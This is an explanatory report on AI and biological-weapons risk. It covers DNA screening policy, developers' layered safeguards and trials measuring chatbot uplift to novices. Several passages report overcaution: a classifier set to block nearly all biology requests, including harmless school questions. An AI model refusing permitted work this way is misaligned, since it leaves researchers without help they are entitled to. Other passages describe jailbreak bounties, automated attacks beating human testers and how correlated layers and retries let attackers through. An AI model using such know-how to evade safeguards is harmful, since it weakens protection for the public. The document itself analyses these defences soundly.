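Synthesis companies set up a consortium for voluntary screening in 2009, but a company that screens carefully competes with others that skip the expense. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a stricter policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified, check their customers, report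 suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The rules also cover benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in a laboratory, which will have to refuse unauthorised jobs. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. NTI wants Congress to extend it to them by combining two pending bipartisan bills. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that foreign suppliers may also adopt screening to keep selling to the United States, while Britain, the European Union and New Zealand pursue efforts of their own.

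People who disagree about chatbots can agree on screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids. In June 2026, NSCEB (2026), a US commission on biotechnology and national security, reported that 69 people, including the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory. Sayash Kapoor, one of Peppin's co-reviewers, also signed it, according to Berkman Klein Center's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026). The letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), called the evidence about AI's present effect on biological threats "genuinely mixed" and said that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". AI companies have a reason to like a safeguard that someone else has to operate, but executives of DNA companies signed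 as well.

Screening has gaps, so it works better alongside a chatbot's safeguards than in place of them. The New York Times describes a study in which AI design tools produced thousands of variants of dangerous sequences that screening software failed to detect. The researchers proposed a fix, but the study shows that AI can weaken physical barriers as well as informational ones. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a goal of having more than 80% of providers check both orders and customers by 2030, which suggests that many suppliers may not screen well now, or at all. Screening also would not have flagged the suspect in Gujarat, whom police accused of trying to extract a toxin from a plant.

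### What would count against the sceptics

A controlled trial would weaken this case most if novices with a chatbot completed a long series of harmless laboratory tasks much more often than novices with only the internet. Better plans on paper would count for less, since sceptics already accept that a model can write a good plan. Success at one simple technique would also count for less, because the sceptics' argument is about the difficulty of completing many steps.

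Researchers could test the lesson from Stepnogorsk more closely by giving a team in an unfamiliar laboratory a difficult but harmless procedure and forbidding any contact with the people who developed it. If the team did about as well with a chatbot as other teams did with a visiting expert, the result would seriously weaken Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. She herself wants researchers to observe scientists using AI in real experiments, to see what they can do, where they get stuck and how they solve the problem. Such observations could also show whether Palacios is right to worry about experienced people.

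Automation could undermine the sceptical view. If a person could send instructions to a robotic or commercial laboratory and receive a finished product, much less would depend on their own skill, and the laboratory's checks would matter more. A criminal case could also undermine this view if investigators showed that a chatbot had helped an untrained attacker overcome a practical obstacle that had stopped them before.

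A few more years without a major attack would prove much less. Biological attacks were rare long before chatbots existed, so both sides would expect most years to pass without one.

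## The developers' case that layered safeguards contain the risk

OpenAI and Anthropic argue that a model may well contain enough knowledge to help an attacker, but that the attacker would find it very hard to get that help. They don't rely on the sceptics' argument that models only repeat what a search would find. Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that this "may have been true in 2024 but is definitely not true today" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*).

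Besides training a model to refuse dangerous requests, a developer can remove dangerous text from the training data, run classifiers over requests and answers, look for suspicious patterns across conversations, close accounts, and reserve the fullest answers for people it has vetted. The case for these layers depends on an assumption, set out in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), that making a biological weapon is complicated enough that a non-expert would probably need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If so, the safeguards can miss some dangerous sentences and still work, as long as they stop anyone from getting good answers reliably for the length of a project.

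### When the stronger safeguards apply

Most of these layers cost money and hinder honest users, so developers don't apply all of them to every model. They set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they say they will apply stronger safeguards.

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new kind of weapon. OpenAI's nearest equivalent to CB-1 is its "High" rating, which means a model can meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats.

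Anthropic first applied its stronger safeguards to biology in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, under a set of protections it called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). OpenAI first did so that July with ChatGPT Agent, a tool that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user.

Neither company had shown that its model crossed the threshold for stronger safeguards. Anthropic had run a trial in which people spent two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, against 25% for those who had only the internet. The ratio, 2.53, was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, and every plan still contained critical failures. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, likewise said publicly that the company had no definitive evidence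 that ChatGPT Agent could guide a novice to severe harm. A rating of "High" therefore means that the developer could not be confident a model was safe without extra protection, which is much weaker than proof that a beginner could build a weapon with it.

Anthropic has since become more confident, though not consistently, that its models are dangerous. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) stated that the company's assessments show Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift. A month later, the *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, called it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, and said the company was treating Fable 5.1 as if it did.

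The same document places the model below CB-2 because it seldom produces new ideas, shows poor strategic judgement and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. No expert who tested it rated it as the equal of a world-leading specialist. But one of Anthropic's exercises gives some evidence against that placement. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the five biologists specialised in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Five teams are too few to settle much, and planning a crop's defence is a different task from building a weapon. Still, a model that lets generalists nearly match specialists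 provides a fair part of what CB-2 describes.

The newest pair of models follows the same arrangement. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which relaxes some of these safeguards. Whether the chatbot will discuss advanced virology therefore depends on the safeguards rather than on the model's underlying knowledge.

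### Removing the text before training

Data filtering is the only layer meant to keep the model from learning dangerous knowledge in the first place, so that someone who gets past every other safeguard can extract less.

The experiment by O'Brien and colleagues showed that filtering training data can work well in small models. There is less evidence from commercial models. Anthropic writes that it deliberately removed some training data to reduce dangerous abilities in Claude Opus 4.6, and that this somewhat hampered the model in its biology tests, but it doesn't say by how much. The model still scored 48% on a test of practical virology on which human experts averaged 22%. Anthropic also thinks that a sophisticated attacker who obtained the model's weights could plausibly undo the filtering with further training.

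Filtering has a drawback for a company that wants to sell to biologists, because a developer can switch off a classifier for a vetted scientist but can't restore the missing knowledge for one customer. The more a developer relies on filtering, the less it can offer through a trusted-access programme. This probably helps to explain why Anthropic relies so heavily on classifiers.

### Classifiers on requests and answers

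Anthropic builds its classifiers from what it calls a constitution, a set of plain-language rules about which content to allow or block. Its researchers use the rules to produce many example requests and answers, including disguised ones, and train the classifiers to sort them. When a new danger or kind of false alarm appears, they can revise the rules, produce new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

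Checking both requests and answers is useful because danger hidden in one may be visible in the other. A user may disguise a dangerous question as part of a story or put it in a code, but an answer that helps an attacker has to contain the dangerous information in some form. If the attacker asks for the answer to be disguised too, the request may be easier to recognise.

When the classifier on Fable 5 flags a request, Anthropic's system passes it to Opus 5, a less capable model, instead of refusing it. A student with a harmless question will usually still get a decent answer, while an attacker is left with the weaker model and its safeguards.

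Anthropic deliberately sets its classifier to block some requests that are very likely harmless but close to dangerous ones, a buffer it calls the safety margin. A wider margin catches more disguised requests but also annoys more people. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 wider than for any earlier model, and at launch the classifier blocked almost all biology requests. The company knew this would frustrate biologists, but believed the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months.

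In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the margin by rewriting the rules with advice from experts and retraining the classifier. It found that transfers to the weaker model over biology then fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork now mostly go through, but those about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still don't. Anthropic therefore says Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

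### What the published tests found

Anthropic published the first large test of this method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). In one part, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to make a guarded Claude model answer ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on question after question. But the guarded model, a prototype, refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

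The researchers then built a more practical version and tested it against 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The new version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary users' requests and needed 23.7% more computing power.

These impressive results come from two different systems. The first held out against human testers, but it cost too much to run and refused too many harmless requests to be sold. The later version was practical to sell, but when Anthropic opened it to a public challenge in February 2025, four people got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

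*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it, since a list of harmless-looking steps may mean something else in context. A light check screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a heavier classifier. Anthropic's researchers report that this uses about a fortieth of the computing power needed to run the heavier classifier on every exchange. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic, and the researchers report strong protection against universal jailbreaks after more than 1,700 hours of attempts.

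The 0.05% refusal rate is an average across all users, most of whom never ask about microbes, so the rate for biology questions could be much higher. If one exchange in 200 concerns biology and all the refusals fall there, the classifier blocks one biology question in ten. That could infuriate a microbiologist, even if a lawyer using the same chatbot never noticed the classifier.

A small outside test of Fable 5 found this pattern in an extreme form. Before the August change, a tester known only as seconds0 gave the model 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test. The classifier blocked 43 of them (36%), including all 15 in high-school biology and 11 of 15 in virology, but none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The older model Opus 4.8 answered every question. The test is weak evidence about exact rates because it had only 15 questions per subject and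 its author is anonymous, but it agrees with Anthropic's statement that the company had deliberately blocked nearly all biology.

Anthropic has not published a miss rate for the current classifier, so outsiders can't tell how many dangerous requests it misses. The company gives a figure for the fall in transfers, but says only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use content. The 85% reduction in blocked biology questions could be a pure improvement, or the new classifier could also be letting a few more dangerous ones through.

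Anthropic pays people to find attacks that its classifiers miss. According to its February report, it offered up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 people a month took part. Participants work on eight set questions that the classifiers should block. Anthropic learned of no publicly known universal jailbreak against its upgraded classifiers from May 2025 to February 2026. Testers found some privately, most of which seemed to make the model's answers worse. Anthropic had fixed all but the latest, though the fixes took longer than it had hoped.

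The October 2026 update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* makes that record less reassuring. The company built an automated system to attack its biology classifiers and compared it with the paid human testers on the same eight questions and three generations of classifier. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took one to two days, while the humans had taken weeks to months. Developers can use such a system to find weaknesses before attackers do, but the result also means that the human testers had missed many weaknesses, so their finding few was always weaker evidence of safety than it seemed.

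### Patterns across conversations, and account bans

A real-time classifier must work almost instantly, usually from a single conversation, so it could miss a project spread over many sessions that each look innocent. Developers can also review conversations afterwards, which they call offline monitoring, using slower and more powerful classifiers that may detect the pattern across sessions. OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT Agent similarly included systems that flag worrying requests for an expert to read.

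This layer has had a mixed history at Anthropic. In May 2025, Anthropic listed stronger offline classifiers in its plan for spotting jailbreaks. By February 2026 it had given them less priority because it hadn't found the results useful enough to act on. Its later description of Fable 5's safeguards lists offline monitoring again. By January 2027, the company wants software that can investigate patterns across many users with little or no human help, though the first version will concentrate on cyberattacks. The layer best suited to catching a patient, careful attacker may therefore be among the less developed ones.

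If reviewers find misuse, the company can close the account and, in serious cases, tell the authorities. In its September threat-intelligence review, Anthropic (2026) reports that it disrupted misuse in seven areas, including biology, between December 2025 and August 2026. It says it used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. These cases show that investigators find people whom the automatic filters did not deter, but not how many they miss.

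A ban stops a user from experimenting further under the same name, though they keep what they have already read and may open another account. A refusal only delays an attacker by a few seconds, but a ban carries the risk of an investigation that could bring in the police.

### Fuller access for people the company has checked

Trusted access is partly a safeguard and partly a remedy for the harm other safeguards cause. A company that knows who a virologist is and what they work on can remove the classifier for them and keep it strict for everyone else.

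In February 2026 Anthropic described three groups with such exemptions. One large life-sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions. US government users with Secret or Top Secret clearance could use a version without classifiers on closed networks. The third group was everyone else with an exemption, a few hundred people. Until November 2025 Anthropic exempted large organisations as a whole, but since then it has exempted individual employees who can show they need it. It also runs a Life Sciences Verification Program, through which researchers can apply for versions of its models with looser biology safeguards.

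Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker might get approved for an exemption, or steal the login key of a customer who has one, and considers this unlikely "though not implausible". It monitors how exempt customers use the model and searches criminal markets for leaked keys. Vetting works best against outsiders with no credible reason to ask for an exemption. It would have been less effective against Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher suspected of sending the anthrax letters, because he had the job, employer and professional need that a reviewer would look for. Anthropic also expects to grant more exemptions over time, so the other layers will not cover a growing group of customers.

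### The arithmetic of layers

The appeal of several layers is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a dangerous request has to pass refusal training, a classifier on the request and a classifier on the answer, and that each misses 10% of dangerous requests. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Three mediocre filters together stop 999 requests in 1,000. A fourth of the same quality would bring the leak down to one in 10,000.

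The weak word in that calculation is "independent". A request disguised well enough to fool one filter is more likely to fool the next, particularly if the developer trained both on similar examples. Suppose 90% of dangerous requests are plain and each layer misses only 2% of them, while the other 10% are cleverly disguised and each layer misses 82% of those. Each layer still misses 10% overall, exactly as before. But the share that passes all three is now

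0.9 × 0.02³ + 0.1 × 0.82³ ≈ 0.055, or 5.5%.

That is 55 times the first answer, even though each layer's miss rate is unchanged. A developer who publishes only those rates has therefore not told the public how well the whole system works.

Layers can block more than they would if their failures were independent, provided the developer chooses layers that fail on different things. A classifier that reads answers is unaffected by how persuasively the request was worded. If it catches precisely the cases that the request classifier misses, the two together could let through almost no dangerous answers, even if each is unimpressive alone. This is a good reason to add a new kind of check rather than a third copy of an old one.

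Attackers can also try again. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of getting past the safeguards, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. If the company closes the account after ten blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 1%. If the attacker can open 50 accounts, it rises to 39%. Bans are much more effective when new accounts are hard to open, so identity checks may matter as much as a better classifier.

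If Anthropic is right about the length of the project, an attacker needs more than one success. If safeguards missed 5.5% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who needed 30 separate answers would have to make about 545 attempts on average, and more than 500 of them would be flagged. That person ought to be easy to catch. Real attempts aren't independent, though, because an attacker who finds a disguise that works will reuse it, which makes every later question easy. This is why Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks that leave the quality of the answers intact, and less about tricks that work only once or make the answers much worse.

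In an earlier analysis, the company expected universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten, which could still mean 10 to 20 days of open access over a 100-day project. It has since found them available much less often, at least those that anyone can find with a search. But it concedes that a person might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help, and that it has less confidence in its safeguards if so. Jailbreaks at the forecast rate would be tolerable if attackers needed steady guidance, but the safeguards would not protect against an attacker who needed only one afternoon of access.

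Jailbreaks often exploit overlapping weaknesses. Anthropic counts this in its favour because repairing one weakness may also close others that nobody has found yet. Until the repair is made, however, the overlap helps the attacker, for the reason shown in the second sum.

A layer also has to be running to reduce risk. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its blocking classifiers had not covered its contractors' traffic for eleven months. The classifiers blocked nothing in those conversations, however well they had scored in tests. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the practical danger may have been modest, but no calculation based on test results would have included this gap.

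### What the developers say remains

Anthropic acknowledges that some risk remains. In a February 2026 report, it judged its models' contribution to catastrophe from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". In September it called the same risk "low, but still not negligible". For new kinds of weapon, it judged the risk in February to be low, but with substantial uncertainty. In its roadmap, the company says it can maintain the rigour of its protections but cannot promise any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers, because they adapt.

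These judgements are qualitative. Anthropic doesn't attach a probability to "low", so a reader can't tell whether the step up from "very low" means the risk is 50% higher or ten times as high. That difference matters a great deal for a harm on the scale of a pandemic.

The companies also accept that they will keep refusing some harmless requests. Anthropic has changed its view of how many such refusals are acceptable as its models have improved. In February it had not extended its classifiers to cover research that might lead to new weapons, partly because this could hold back useful biology, and it doubted that any way of making that risk very low would be worth the harm to society. By the summer it had restricted dual-use research biology on its Mythos-class models, even though it judged them to be below the CB-2 threshold. In effect, it had decided that the danger of waiting for the threshold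 now outweighed the burden on researchers.

Finally, the developers judge that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Anthropic says it sees biology and medicine as AI's greatest opportunity for good, but its formal argument in the February report is that continued development benefits society on balance because it keeps Anthropic in a position to do useful things, such as making safety practices practical for others and informing the world about AI. A critic could accept every figure about classifiers and still reject that argument, since it depends on whether the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier, and the company has an obvious interest in the answer.

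Barak makes a narrower case that is easier to defend. He couldn't say for sure that ChatGPT Agent would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but he believed it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without safeguards like the ones OpenAI had added. That is a strong argument for having the safeguards, but whether they are good enough to justify the release depends partly on how much an unguarded model would help the people they are meant to stop.

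## Does a chatbot help a beginner more than an internet search does?

Two trials released in February 2026 compared beginners using chatbots with beginners using only the internet, and their results seem to disagree. In one, beginners worked in a laboratory, and those with chatbots completed a long series of tasks about as rarely as those without. In the other, beginners answered written biology problems, and those with chatbots were right more than three times as often as those without and beat experts on some tests.

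### The early planning trials

The RAND and OpenAI trials in Peppin's review are now mainly of historical interest, because the models they used have long been superseded. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes the RAND trial, which used chatbots from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three each played a violent group in one of four imaginary scenarios. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two chatbots. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan for a biological attack, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it. Experts in biology and security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

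The teams with chatbots averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52, and no team's plan was good enough to carry out. If chatbots made no difference, a gap of at least this size would appear about 64% of the time, so the result is not evidence that chatbots made the plans worse. It is also not good evidence that they couldn't help. One of the two chatbots refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google, so the result partly reflects how chatbots refused questions in 2023.

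The make-up of a team seemed to matter more than its tools. RAND added three teams that had chatbots but an unusual mix of skills. Two of them knew little about biology or chatbots, and their plans came last and third from last among all 15. The third team, made up of people skilled at jailbreaking, came first, but judging from its chat logs, this appeared to be due to careful reading of published papers and not to the chatbot. The experts also scored its plan without the group discussion in which they lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average, and a cut of that size would have moved it out of first place.

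OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes the company's trial with 50 biologists and 50 students. Everyone had the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group also had GPT-4. OpenAI asked them all to complete five research tasks about different stages of making a biological threat. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the biologists with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points more than those without it, and the students 0.25 more. Neither gain was statistically significant. Only the biologists had a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse, so their larger gain doesn't show that GPT-4 helps experts more than students.

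OpenAI acknowledged that a trial with 100 people could detect only very large effects. It also saw in participants' search histories that detailed information, even about quite dangerous agents, was easier to find online than it had expected.

Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that nobody should consider either result conclusive. RAND and OpenAI evidently did not consider them conclusive either. RAND later published Brent and McKelvey's warning that models already raise the risk, and in June 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the company's high-risk rating for biology.

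### Eight weeks at the bench

A week after the Fortune report, the research group Active Site began a much more demanding trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The group recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Most were undergraduates and about half came from a biological field, but none had spent more than two weeks on the relevant kinds of hands-on work.

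The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They had goals but no instructions or teacher, so they had to work out a method, pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment themselves. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

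The tasks used harmless materials and together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure, which the researchers chose before the trial began, was the share of people who completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

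Nine successes are too few to show which group did better. If one more person with a chatbot had succeeded and one fewer without, the chatbot group would have been ahead by 6.5% to 5.3%. The researchers estimated that people with chatbots were 0.79 times as likely to finish as people without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with chatbots cutting a beginner's chances by about three-quarters or making success more than two and a half times as likely.

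Hong and colleagues had expected many more successes. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chatbot group would finish. In a separate survey, subject experts and people with a strong record in forecasting predicted 12% and 27%. The internet group's actual rate was much lower, and at that rate a trial this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a chatbot that doubled the odds of success.

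An effect at the upper end of the interval would matter in practice. The internet group's 6.6% multiplied by 2.62 is about 17%, so about one beginner in six would finish instead of one in 15. Given the trial's results, a much larger effect is unlikely, at least for these models and users. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the numbers give "some confidence there was not a large effect", which is about as strong a claim as they support.

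### Partial progress

Because so few people finished, the researchers also looked at how far the others got. They combined the results of all five tasks in the trial (the three core tasks, a basic skill test at the start and a measurement task at the end) in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. From this model, they estimated that a person with a chatbot was 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect, but the estimated probability of at least some benefit was about 85%.

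The chatbot group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who never starts a task misses every later step in it, so an early lead tends to carry through. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps put the probability that chatbots helped people get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

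Chatbots helped most clearly with growing cells. Of the people with chatbots, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the chatbot users succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% against 62.5%), but one significant result among several comparisons should be treated with some caution.

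More than half of the internet group also learned to grow cells without a chatbot or a teacher. The researchers had expected this to be hard because people normally learn from a mentor how to keep cells uncontaminated and judge by eye whether they are healthy. The result suggests that people who stress tacit knowledge may overestimate how much of a barrier some of these skills are. But few participants completed the whole sequence, which suggests that other parts of the work are a much greater barrier.

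In the chat logs, models gave usable step-by-step guidance for growing cells but often suggested the wrong materials for assembling DNA. So the chatbot group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, which makes sense for skills people can learn by watching someone do them.

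Between the second and eighth weeks, people with chatbots came to think the chatbots had helped them less, while people without them became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped.

Unlike an attacker, participants in the trial didn't have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials without attracting attention or join the tasks into one continuous project. But they also couldn't study at home, ask another person for help or use a chatbot outside the sessions, all of which an attacker could do. Two funders, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body set up by AI companies) and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

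### Written problems on a screen

Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested 57 beginners on eight sets of difficult biosecurity problems. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between having chatbots and having only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer computer-based task, with or without chatbots. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

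With chatbots, beginners' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, making it about 3.4 times as high. By the researchers' measure, they were 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That interval is for an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers for each wrong one and comes out somewhat higher than a simple ratio of percentages. By either measure the difference is large and very unlikely to be due to chance, though beginners with chatbots still got about five problems in six wrong.

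The study had human experts' scores for four of the eight sets of problems, and the beginners with chatbots beat the experts on three. On questions about human pathogens, for example, the beginners scored 41% and the experts 31%. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and couldn't use AI or consult colleagues, while the beginners were meant to have ample time. The experts did better on the fourth set, a test of molecular biology, where they scored 33% and the beginners 25%.

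Chatbots gave an advantage on every set of problems except one, a long virology task on which people with them scored 53% and people without them scored 58%. The researchers had given every participant the scientific paper that the task was based on, and they suspect that this removed the advantage because nobody had to search for the right source. If so, much of a chatbot's value to a beginner may lie in finding and selecting material, as people who worry about chatbots have argued. The evidence is shaky, though, because the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

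Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the people with chatbots had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. This slightly overstates the finding. The researchers used a language model to analyse what participants wrote about their work, and 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty, but some may have run into a refusal without mentioning it. The problems were also test questions about dual-use subjects, which a well-designed safeguard might reasonably allow, and not open requests for a weapon. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, the first model to which Anthropic applied its stronger biology safeguards. The result is a bad sign for the ordinary safeguards of mid-2025, but it is little evidence about the classifiers that developers have added since.

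The study has other weaknesses. Ten people answered most of the written questions, and the researchers alternated the conditions instead of assigning them at random. Some participants had experience testing language models, so they may have been beginners in biology but not in using chatbots. A few found online copies of questions from two of the public tests. None of this seems likely to explain a threefold difference, but it makes the exact size less certain.

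Participants were also overconfident. When people with chatbots said they were completely confident in an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for people without chatbots. Overconfidence matters more in a lab than in an on-screen test, because a mistake there can waste a week's work and the person may not know which step caused it.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

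One of the eight sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, which AI developers use heavily to assess biological risk. Its questions are about practical problems in virology laboratories, such as what might have gone wrong in an experiment, and many include images. Each question offers several statements, and the person or model must select all the correct ones and no others.

This marking scheme makes the scores look low. Suppose a question has five statements and an expert judges each one correctly 74% of the time. If the judgements are independent, the expert gets the whole question right only

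0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74 ≈ 0.22, or 22%

of the time, which is about what real experts score. By the same calculation, a model that judges each statement correctly 89% of the time scores 56%.

The newest scores here come from the document Anthropic published with Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. The table shows them next to people's results.

| Who answered | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5% | Zhang and colleagues |
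| Expert virologists without AI | 22% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Novices with mid-2025 models | 28% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 47% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 50% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 alone | 56% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 57% | Anthropic |

The test is good evidence that models know a lot about troubleshooting, including details that rarely get into textbooks. It is much weaker evidence about what a beginner could do with that knowledge. The experts who wrote the questions had already noticed the problem, described it in the right terms and supplied a clear picture. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not be able to do any of that. The test also doesn't measure whether a beginner could carry out the advice.

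Developers used to get some reassurance from tests like this. While models scored below experts, a company could argue that its model couldn't replace one. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, points out in an essay for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that this argument no longer works. Models now beat experts on most such tests, so a company can't tell from a high score whether the danger is slight or serious.

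### How both results can be right

The on-screen study measured whether people could solve written problems, and language models are very good at producing answers. The laboratory trial measured whether people could do the physical work that remains once they have the right answer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, also suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

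Because the work is a long sequence of tasks, a chatbot can help a person with nine steps out of ten and leave the completion rate unchanged if nearly everyone gets stuck on the tenth. Something like this seems to have happened in the laboratory, where people with chatbots advanced further but mostly failed to finish. Counting only the people who finished would miss that help and how close some of the others came. Those near misses matter because the next model might be better at the step that stopped them.

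People also don't get everything they could out of a model. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49%, while beginners using models scored 25%. About 83% of the people with chatbots tried to check the answers, and Zhang and colleagues found that those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. In the laboratory, 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded a picture, though a photograph is an obvious way to show a chatbot what has gone wrong. But neither uploading more pictures nor using chatbots more heavily predicted success at growing cells, so a lack of effort can't be the whole explanation.

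If participants had trusted the model more, they would have scored higher on the written tests, but they could have done worse in the laboratory, where models often recommended the wrong materials. A beginner needs to know when to trust a chatbot, and that takes some of the expertise the chatbot is supposed to replace.

Safeguards don't explain the difference. Participants in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial used chatbots with the safety classifiers switched off, yet they gained less than Zhang's participants, who used models with safeguards in place. Ordinary users would face more obstacles than the laboratory participants did, so the trial may overestimate how much a chatbot would help them.

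The trial may also underestimate how much a chatbot helps. Righetti notes that beginners may need time to learn to use a model well, and that other developers can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. Lee and colleagues tested an early example of such tools, AI agents that run biologists' software themselves instead of relying on the user to do it. Righetti still thinks the trial showed that the risk in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. The result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions, and several of them lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat.

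### Trials of 2026 models

Both February studies tested models from the middle of 2025. The most detailed results for newer models come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with each release. These results suggest more uplift, but mostly for people with advanced training and only on written tasks.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial of Claude Mythos Preview with biologists who had doctorates but no background in weapons or defence. They had 16 hours to write a full laboratory procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 possible errors, each serious enough to make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, and their procedures were significantly better than those of six people who had only the internet. Ten people who used an older model, Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6 errors.

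None of them wrote a complete procedure. Even the best one contained two fatal errors and would have failed if followed. Anthropic had set an average of fewer than 1.8 fatal errors as its threshold for a notable result, and Mythos Preview's users averaged well above that. The model averaged 4.0 when it wrote procedures alone, so the biologists' training doesn't seem to have prevented many of its mistakes.

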